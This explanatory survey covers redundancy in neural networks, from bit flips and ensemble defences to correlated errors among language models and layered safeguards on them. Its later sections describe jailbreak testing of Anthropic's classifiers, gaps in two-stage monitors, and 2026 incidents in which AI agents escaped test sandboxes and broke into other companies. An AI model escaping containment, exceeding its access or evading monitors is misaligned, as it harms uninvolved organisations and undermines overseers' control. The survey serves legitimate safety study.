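Engineers can run several neural networks on the same input and combine their answers by voting or averaging. If the networks are identical copies, the vote protects against faulty hardware but not against a mistake the network has learned. Researchers therefore build ensembles, in which the networks differ. Ensembles can reduce ordinary errors, but they have done much less against attackers. Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, so a vote among them is less reliable than it looks.

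### Flipped bits

A computer stores each weight as bits, and a particle of radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip one of them. Redinbo (2023), in *Safe Use of Neural Networks*, considers networks on ordinary commercial hardware extremely reliable. Bit flips are a greater danger in orbit and in medical systems exposed to high-energy radiation.

The harm depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, some bits set the scale of a number and others its exact value. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest scale bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which dominates any sum that includes it.

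*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that flipping a single bit could cut accuracy by more than a tenth, for example from 90% to below 81%, in about half of a network's weights on average. An attacker can flip bits with Rowhammer, which accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows.

Having many weights does not by itself make a network redundant, because redundancy requires another way of doing the same job. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested random damage on OPT-125M, a small language model with about 125 million weights. The researchers stored the weights as 8-bit integers and flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits at random. In this format, no flip can make a weight astronomically large. The model's performance still collapsed occasionally, and when the researchers replayed the flips from those trials one at a time, they found single flips that caused the collapse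 by themselves.

A vote among identical copies of a network on separate chips protects against random hardware faults, because a network normally gives the same output for the same input. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, showed one image to a trained network 10,000 times and got the same result each time. They did not test a vote between identical networks, because they expected it to reveal only random hardware errors.

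Complete copies use many resources, but other checks use fewer. *ReaLM* (2025) rates duplicated circuits high for detecting faults but low for hardware efficiency, and notes that error-correcting codes already deal effectively with faults in memory. Redinbo proposes checking for faults in the calculation itself by computing check values in two ways and comparing them.

In a simplified version, a layer receives the inputs 2 and 3 and calculates two outputs, 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14, which add up to 31. An engineer can add up each input's weights in advance, which gives 1 + 4 = 5 and 5 + 2 = 7. The computer then calculates 2 × 5 + 3 × 7, which is also 31. If a fault changes the 14 to 22, the totals no longer match, and the computer repeats the calculation. In a layer with 1,000 outputs, the check takes about as much multiplication as one extra output, while a full copy takes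 as much as another 1,000. Redinbo's codes use several check values and allow for small rounding differences.

These checks confirm only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly. If a network has learned to read a badly written 7 as a 1, the totals still match and every copy outputs 1.

### Making the networks different

The simplest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to start each network from different random weights, so that training on the same examples still produces different weights. Researchers can also train the networks on different examples, give them different architectures or assign them different tasks, such as telling apart only some of the classes.

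The networks in a group can vote, or a program can average their scores for each class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, describe averaging as the standard method and note that it improves accuracy and estimates of uncertainty.

Doran and Reif measured the effect of some of these differences using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used convolutional networks and fully connected ones, in which each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer. Within each type, they varied how many bits the network used for its weights and signals. They trained the networks on 60,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others.

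In one experiment, they accepted an answer only if two networks agreed on it. An ordinary classifier has no way to answer "don't know", so disagreement provides a useful warning:

| Networks | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fully connected network | 98.40% | 1.60% | – |
| One convolutional network | 99.58% | 0.42% | – |
| Two fully connected networks | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
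| Two convolutional networks | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| One of each type | 98.23% | 0.19% | 1.58% |

Adding a second convolutional network halved the first network's undetected errors, from 42 images to 21, and left 46 images undecided. Pairing the first network with a fully connected one instead reduced the errors to 19 but left 158 images undecided. Using a different architecture helped little more here because the fully connected network was also less accurate.

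The networks shared far more errors than they would have if their errors had been independent. With independent errors, both networks in the mixed pair would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 10,000 images, but they gave the same wrong digit on 19. For the two convolutional networks, the expected number was about 0.2 and the actual number was 21. Knight and Leveson had found the same pattern in programs written by different people.

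Doran and Reif also added up the scores of two convolutional networks and took the digit with the highest total, so that every image got an answer. The best pair was right 99.66% of the time, while its members were right 99.51% and 99.61% of the time separately. The pair's gain over the better member is five images in 10,000, which could be chance.

Training the networks on different data did not help either. Doran and Reif trained two networks of identical design on 30,000 images each and added their scores. The pair reached 99.50–99.57% accuracy, slightly below the 99.51–99.61% of single networks trained on all 60,000 images. Halving the training data lowered each network's accuracy by about as much as combining the two raised it. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, so ensembles may gain more on harder tasks.

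### Why an attack on one network fools others

An attacker who knows the weights of every network in an ensemble can attack the ensemble directly. Three networks whose scores are averaged form one larger network, and the attacker can follow the gradient of its loss. An attacker without the weights may still succeed, because adversarial examples made for one network often transfer to others.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to what networks learn from photographs. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are useful on ordinary photographs but so faint that a small alteration can reverse them. Networks trained separately on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns, so an alteration that reverses them can fool all the networks.

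To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then changed the label to that class. A photograph that still clearly showed a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these photographs and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
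|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with a new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with a new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test because it might label every altered photograph of a dog as a cat. A network that learned only what people can see would then classify real dogs as cats and score below the 10% expected from guessing. The networks reached 43.7%, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

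Ilyas and colleagues then compared five architectures. Those that learned most from the altered photographs were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network. This supports their explanation of transfer, but there may be others. They acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns, and *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarises an older theory that different networks draw similar boundaries between classes.

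A vote gives a wrong answer only if enough networks choose the same wrong class, which is harder for an attacker to arrange than getting each one to make some mistake. According to *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), attacks that aim for one particular wrong class transfer between networks less often than attacks that aim for any mistake. But they transfer much better, even to networks with very different architectures, if the attacker creates them using a network that has had a little adversarial training.

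### Combining weak defences

If each defence stops some attacks, a combination of several might stop most of them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations with adaptive attacks. For each combination, they took 100 random test images, set aside those the network already got wrong, and looked for the smallest change that fooled it. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

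Feature squeezing, one of the combinations, runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a blurred copy. If the three outputs differ too much, it reports an attack. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and blurring removes large changes to a few, so the two methods should complement each other.

| Defence | Average change needed on MNIST | Average change needed on CIFAR-10 |
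|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Blurring | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Both, with comparison of the outputs | 4.76 | 0.60 |

He and colleagues fooled the combination on every image they attacked. On MNIST, fooling the combination required a change 23% larger than fooling its stronger part alone. On CIFAR-10, it required a smaller change than fooling the stronger part alone, probably because the attack on the reduced colours alone had not found the smallest change possible.

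Another defence recognised the ten digits with 21 networks: one that handled all the digits and 20 specialists that each handled only some. Its designers had assumed that no attack could fool all the relevant networks at once. He et al. added up the losses of those networks and searched for an image that all of them would put in the same wrong class. The attack succeeded on every image, with changes 81% larger than those used to fool a single network.

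They also combined three separately published attack detectors and rejected a CIFAR-10 photograph if any of the three raised an alarm. The change needed for an attack to succeed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. Part of the reason was that photographs made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

These combinations usually made the attacker change the image more, but only somewhat. Three independent barriers would have made the attack far less likely to succeed.

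Some researchers have argued for larger combinations. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many networks, each on images transformed in a different way. It found that two or three transformations could not stop every kind of attack, but suggested that many varied ones could complement each other. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks against such defences and concluded that the defences are less robust than expected. *CARE* (2024) reviewed earlier work and found it still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

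### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble designed to resist attackers. They were concerned that averaging the members' scores lets one member dominate. Suppose two networks each give "dog" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 0, while an attacker gets a third to give "dog" 0 and "car" 20. The average score is 6.7 for "car" and 3.3 for "dog", so the ensemble answers "car" even though two of its three members answer "dog". The median score is 5 for "dog" and 0 for "car", so an ensemble that uses the median gives the right answer, "dog".

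Their rule, CrossMax, builds on this idea. It first subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest remaining score across the members from every member's score. The group's score for each class is the middle of these adjusted scores, or one near the top, such as the third-highest. An attacker therefore gains little by pushing one member's scores to an extreme.

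The members of the main ensemble were layers of a single network, each with its own small classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack made the whole network misclassify a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly indicated a dog. They also gave the network four versions of each photograph, at different resolutions and with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

They reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to the best networks on RobustBench at the time. With some adversarial training, accuracy rose to about 78%, which would have been a record. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy was about 48% without adversarial training and 51% with it.

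Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it on 100 photographs from each collection:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
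| The same, calculated with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with another, and keeping whichever result worked better on each photograph, reduced accuracy to about 11% and 14%. With a sample of 100 photographs, these figures are uncertain by about six points either way, which is small compared with the drop. Zhang and colleagues could not attack the larger or adversarially trained networks behind the highest claims, because those networks and their training code were not public.

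CrossMax and the random changes had mainly hidden the gradient, like many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a separate test. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every photograph was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

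The disagreement between layers was also weaker evidence of independent failure than it seemed, because the attacks targeted only the network's final answer and the attacker had no reason to fool the earlier layers as well. To estimate how independently the members of an ensemble fail, researchers have to attack all of them together.

In the first version of the report, a bug in the evaluation allowed changes up to ten times larger than the rules permitted. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered photographs and checking them with a separate program.

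### Language models that share wrong answers

Language models can also vote, and because many companies make them, a group of models might have varied weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. Whenever two models were both wrong, they checked whether the models gave the same wrong answer.

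| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, average of all pairs | 42% | 60% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

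On HuggingFace, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher when two models had the same basic architecture and 6.6 points higher when they came from the same company. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after allowing for these similarities. On Helm, the regression implies that agreement was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A group made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

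Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues note that one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others, which would make good models more likely to choose it when they err. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both choose the right answer also count as sharing a mistake. These effects could explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models, but they probably don't explain why models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more often.

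Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants and simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so every shared rejection may not have been a mistake.

Engineers also have to weigh diversity against accuracy. In a related simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones.

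### How shared errors affect a vote

Suppose three models answer 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. In the first case, their errors are independent, and a model that is wrong picks one of the three wrong options at random. In the second, a shared misunderstanding makes all three give the same wrong answer to the same 50 questions, and each model's other 50 errors are still independent.

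| Result per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A single model is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| At least two models choose the right answer | 972 | 942 |
| All three choose different answers | 18 | 5 |
| At least two models choose the same wrong answer | 10 | 53 |
| All three choose the same wrong answer | 0.1 | 50 |

The vote still helps, cutting the number of wrong answers from 100 for a single model to 53. But if the errors were independent, it would give only 10. Adding more models would remove most of those 10 but none of the 50 shared errors.

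The last row matters most to anyone who treats agreement as confirmation. About one unanimous answer in 7,000 would be wrong with independent errors, compared with about one in 17 with the shared errors. The number 50 is only an assumption, and Kim and colleagues' 60% does not replace it because it leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Anyone who plans to rely on a vote can measure both on questions with known answers.

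### Models as judges and programmers

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. If both models would make the same mistake, the judge marks a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. They started from an existing formula:

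similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the older version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, which is their agreement above 82% divided by the most it could be. Goel and colleagues changed the formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option.

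Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but were still significant for every judge.

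For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model. Excluding a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to make the judge independent.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The finding is a correlation and doesn't establish a cause. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' cover models released by early or mid-2025, so newer models may differ.

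The same problem could affect several versions of a program if one language model writes them all. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues found that code written by a language model varied less than the code the model had learned from. Changing the instructions or making the model's choices more random did not solve this.

Using models from different companies and with different architectures should help somewhat, judging by the multiple-choice results. But choosing an answer is a different task from writing a program, so those results don't predict how often two programs would fail together. Developers could measure this by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with several models in place of the students.

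## Layered safeguards on language models

Anthropic uses some of its Claude language models to monitor others. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what people ask Claude and what Claude answers, and they block text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system combines redundancy, simplicity and adversarial testing: the filters back up the model's own training, a very simple check now screens all traffic, and Anthropic pays outsiders to try to defeat it. Testing itself caused harm in 2026, when models that companies were testing for hacking ability broke into other organisations' computers.

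### Three layers

The first layer is the model's own training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of writing a request so that the model answers anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of dangerous questions in a subject. They reasoned that a novice would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would help much less.

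This choice also gives the system a clearer specification than an image classifier has. Testers get a fixed list of forbidden questions, and a program scores how much detail they extract compared with an unguarded model's answers.

The second layer is a filter that checks each request before the model answers it. The third checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), this filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a set limit. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice mostly covers. The layers work this way only if they have different weaknesses.

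Both filters are language models with extra training, which starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. Anthropic turns the rules into training examples in several steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
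2. Programs translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model generates new attacks.
4. The trainers add harmless requests from contractors, so that the filters also learn what to let through.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filters. People can read and criticise the rules, which is a form of simplicity, but the filters learn from the examples and may not always follow the rules.

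### The tests of 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to that model's. One report looked like a complete success because of an error in the software around the filters. A test of the filters alone would have missed this error, much as tests of Ariane 5's parts missed a fault that appeared in flight.

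The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A filter that blocked everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a result like this means little without the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version and tested it automatically on attacks that they had kept out of its training:

| | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
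| Additional refusals in ordinary use | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computing | – | 23.7% |

The model's own training stopped only 14% of these attacks, and the filters stopped about 95% of the rest. Adding the filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by about one in 260.

The two results come from different versions. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too much, while the practical version had to pass only the automatic test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in the company's challenge to break the system found one universal jailbreak. Since nobody had found one against the prototype, this presumably happened in a later round.

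### A cheap check before a costly one

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two filters with a single classifier that judges each answer together with the request. This classifier was harder to defeat but needed 50% more computation than the old filters.

To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper check in front of it. The latest check is a probe, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already calculated. As the model writes each token, its layers produce internal signals called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

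p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word does not trigger it.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that reads all of these activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with four billion parameters, needs about eight billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

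The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to the classifier. If the first check costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

In an intermediate version, the first check was a smaller classifier that used about a third as much compute as the classifier it passed traffic to, and it passed on about 10%. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounted for 77% of it. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of the traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

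The first check can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a closer look. Out of 10,000 ordinary conversations, the system sends about 550 for that closer look and refuses five. If the probe were the only check, it could flag only five conversations to keep refusals at the same level, and it would probably miss more attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 program for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer used little computation to reject most of the areas without objects.

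The probe is simple in that it does little calculation, which makes it practical to check everything. It lacks the kind of simplicity that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because its input comes from a huge network that nobody can inspect line by line.

Unlike an ordinary backup, the classifier can't catch attacks that the probe misses, because it checks only what the probe sends it. The system therefore catches an attack only when both stages do. For example, if the probe sent 98% of attacks to the classifier and the classifier caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 93%, less than the classifier alone, so designers have to set the probe to miss very few attacks.

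OpenAI uses a similar sequence to monitor its own models at work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, it also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that its probes let through. If the probes missed the same behaviour 20 times, there would be a 64% chance that at least one case was sent on. Two kinds of activity go straight to the second stage: reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of OpenAI's most advanced models, and use of its coding tool Codex within the company.

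### What the newer figures show

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid attackers, who tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted a serious weakness whenever one attack got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing (old filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
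| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none got all eight answers with at least half the detail. Its refusal rate was measured over a month in which it ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system uses about 1% as much computation as the model.

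Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025. But the old design's rate was only 0.073% in the newer comparison, so the new design explains a drop of about a third at most. The rest must come from other changes, such as different training or limits. The system with the probe refuses slightly more than the two before it, and its main advantage is that it needs less compute.

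Too few serious weaknesses were found to show that the last system is the most robust. At the old filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This calculation still treats attempts as independent, but attackers learn from one attempt to the next, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

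Who does the testing matters more. The paid attackers never found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the third system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort. Many more attempts by the paid attackers might not have revealed them.

### How independent the layers are

The probe and the classifier in the 2026 system have a lot in common. Both learned from the same kind of examples, which Anthropic's models generated from the same written rules. The classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose activations the probe uses. If the rules left out a dangerous subject, neither filter would have examples of it, although Sonnet's own training might still lead it to refuse.

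The probe uses signals inside the guarded model, while the classifier works from the text. Cunningham and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people whose attacks had never served as training data. The probe's and classifier's scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the scores of two classifiers.

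This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but a correlation between scores does not establish how often the two would fail together. The attacks were also recorded earlier, so nobody had adapted them to the combination, and previous ensembles had seemed much more robust before someone attacked all their members at once. The later test with human attackers covered the whole system, but it gave a single result for all the layers.

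Multiplying the failure rates of two layers can overstate their combined benefit. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* summarises OpenAI's figures for that product. The model's training prevented harmful answers to 88% of the requests in one test set, and a separate monitor caught 84% in another. If the two failed independently, about 2% of harmful requests would get past both. But the figures come from different sets of requests, and an attacker would reuse the requests that work. AI Lab Watch considered the shakiest assumption to be that users could not keep jailbreaking the system.

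### Tests by outsiders

Nearly all these figures come from the companies that make the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* was peer-reviewed for the ICLR 2026 conference, but reviewers do not usually repeat a paper's experiments. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report the results.

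AISI and FAR.AI also tested ChatGPT Agent and found weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. AI Lab Watch pointed out that it was still unclear how hard the next weakness would be to find. The same was true after each repair to KataGo, and the only way to find out was to train a new attacker.

Tests before release can also miss problems that appear in normal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long tasks failed during limited use by staff in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

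### When tests reached other organisations

To find out how well a model can hack, testers have to let it try, normally in a sandbox, which is an environment cut off from other computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also escaped its tests and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

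The Parker House elevator test of 1879 injured people who had chosen to ride in the car, whereas the organisations that these models reached had not agreed to take part. A test of this kind therefore needs its own layers of protection, as a dangerous machine does.

Before July, OpenAI monitored only the kinds of model work it considered most risky. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes three safeguards. Alignment is meant to make harmful actions less likely, security measures limit what a model can reach, and monitoring detects what goes wrong. OpenAI redesigned its networks so that one compromised program could not by itself provide internet access. It estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, far more than the 1% for Anthropic's filters, although the two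 systems do different jobs.

The new containment failed a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

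In this case monitoring worked as a backup for containment. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alarm because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the July incident. Neither case shows how often monitoring misses a breach, since unnoticed breaches go unreported.

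An alarm helps only if someone can stop the model in time. OpenAI has built a central control that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, IT之家 reports. The control is built into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not written its own stop function. Most of the delay comes before the instruction is given. In August OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. An hour would have been soon enough in July, but a faster attack could finish before anyone intervened.

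In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had concluded by November that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. These tests depend on the containment they are meant to check, so the outer barriers have to hold when an inner one fails.

### Safety cases for training

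In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, a company may have to present a safety case before it operates a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. The developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, not just list the tests the system has passed.

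OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring written safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

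The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main proposals:

| Part | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check the training tasks by hand and with AI agents; penalise models that exploit flaws in a task; track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further work |
| Containment | Strengthen the sandboxes and the systems around them; attack them repeatedly with versions of the model in training |
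| Monitoring | Watch for unintended actions as they happen; alert someone on duty and pause the run automatically; keep records that nobody can alter |

The three parts match the safeguards that OpenAI set out in August, and each acts at a different stage of a failure. The proposals cover only training, so a company would need separate evidence before using or releasing the model.

Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could stop the run. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Like Otis's brake, the automatic pause is fail-safe because it works without a person's decision. The reviewers are a less certain form of redundancy. If they all rely on the same document, they can all miss the same omission, as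 the successive checks on the Glória's cable did.

The three parts can also interfere with one another. Monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs, so OpenAI proposes that the programs that grade a model in training should not see its reasoning. Some earlier grading programs did see it. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

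Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related plan, under which auditors could block a model's release if its safety case did not convince them. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so companies under commercial pressure would get weak arguments officially approved and carry on. He also thinks that waiting until a model is nearly dangerous leaves too little room to stop, and that release is only one of the risks, since someone could steal the model first. He would prefer limits that don't depend on judging a safety case, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old.

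His objection is strongest for the claim that a model is aligned, which no test can yet establish. It is weaker for claims engineers can check directly, such as how quickly a central control stops a run or whether a sandbox holds against a particular attacker. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, raises the further difficulty that safety engineers usually consider a system in its intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether OpenAI's proposals would be enough but thought carrying them out fully would be far better than current practice.

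There is no common standard for safety cases yet. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that dangers appear during development. The institute plans to develop better ones with developers but does not intend to make them compulsory. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that models must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release.

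## Whether reliability engineering applies to AI

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much they can borrow from the engineers who build aircraft and power plants. Hendrycks (2024) argues for borrowing in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. He places AI safety within safety engineering, which already has principles for finding and managing risks, and says that competent risk managers have to consider rare events with severe consequences. The critics mostly share the aim of managing such risks, but they doubt that the methods work on a system nobody fully understands, or on one whose failures might be deliberate.

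### Trusting only what people understand

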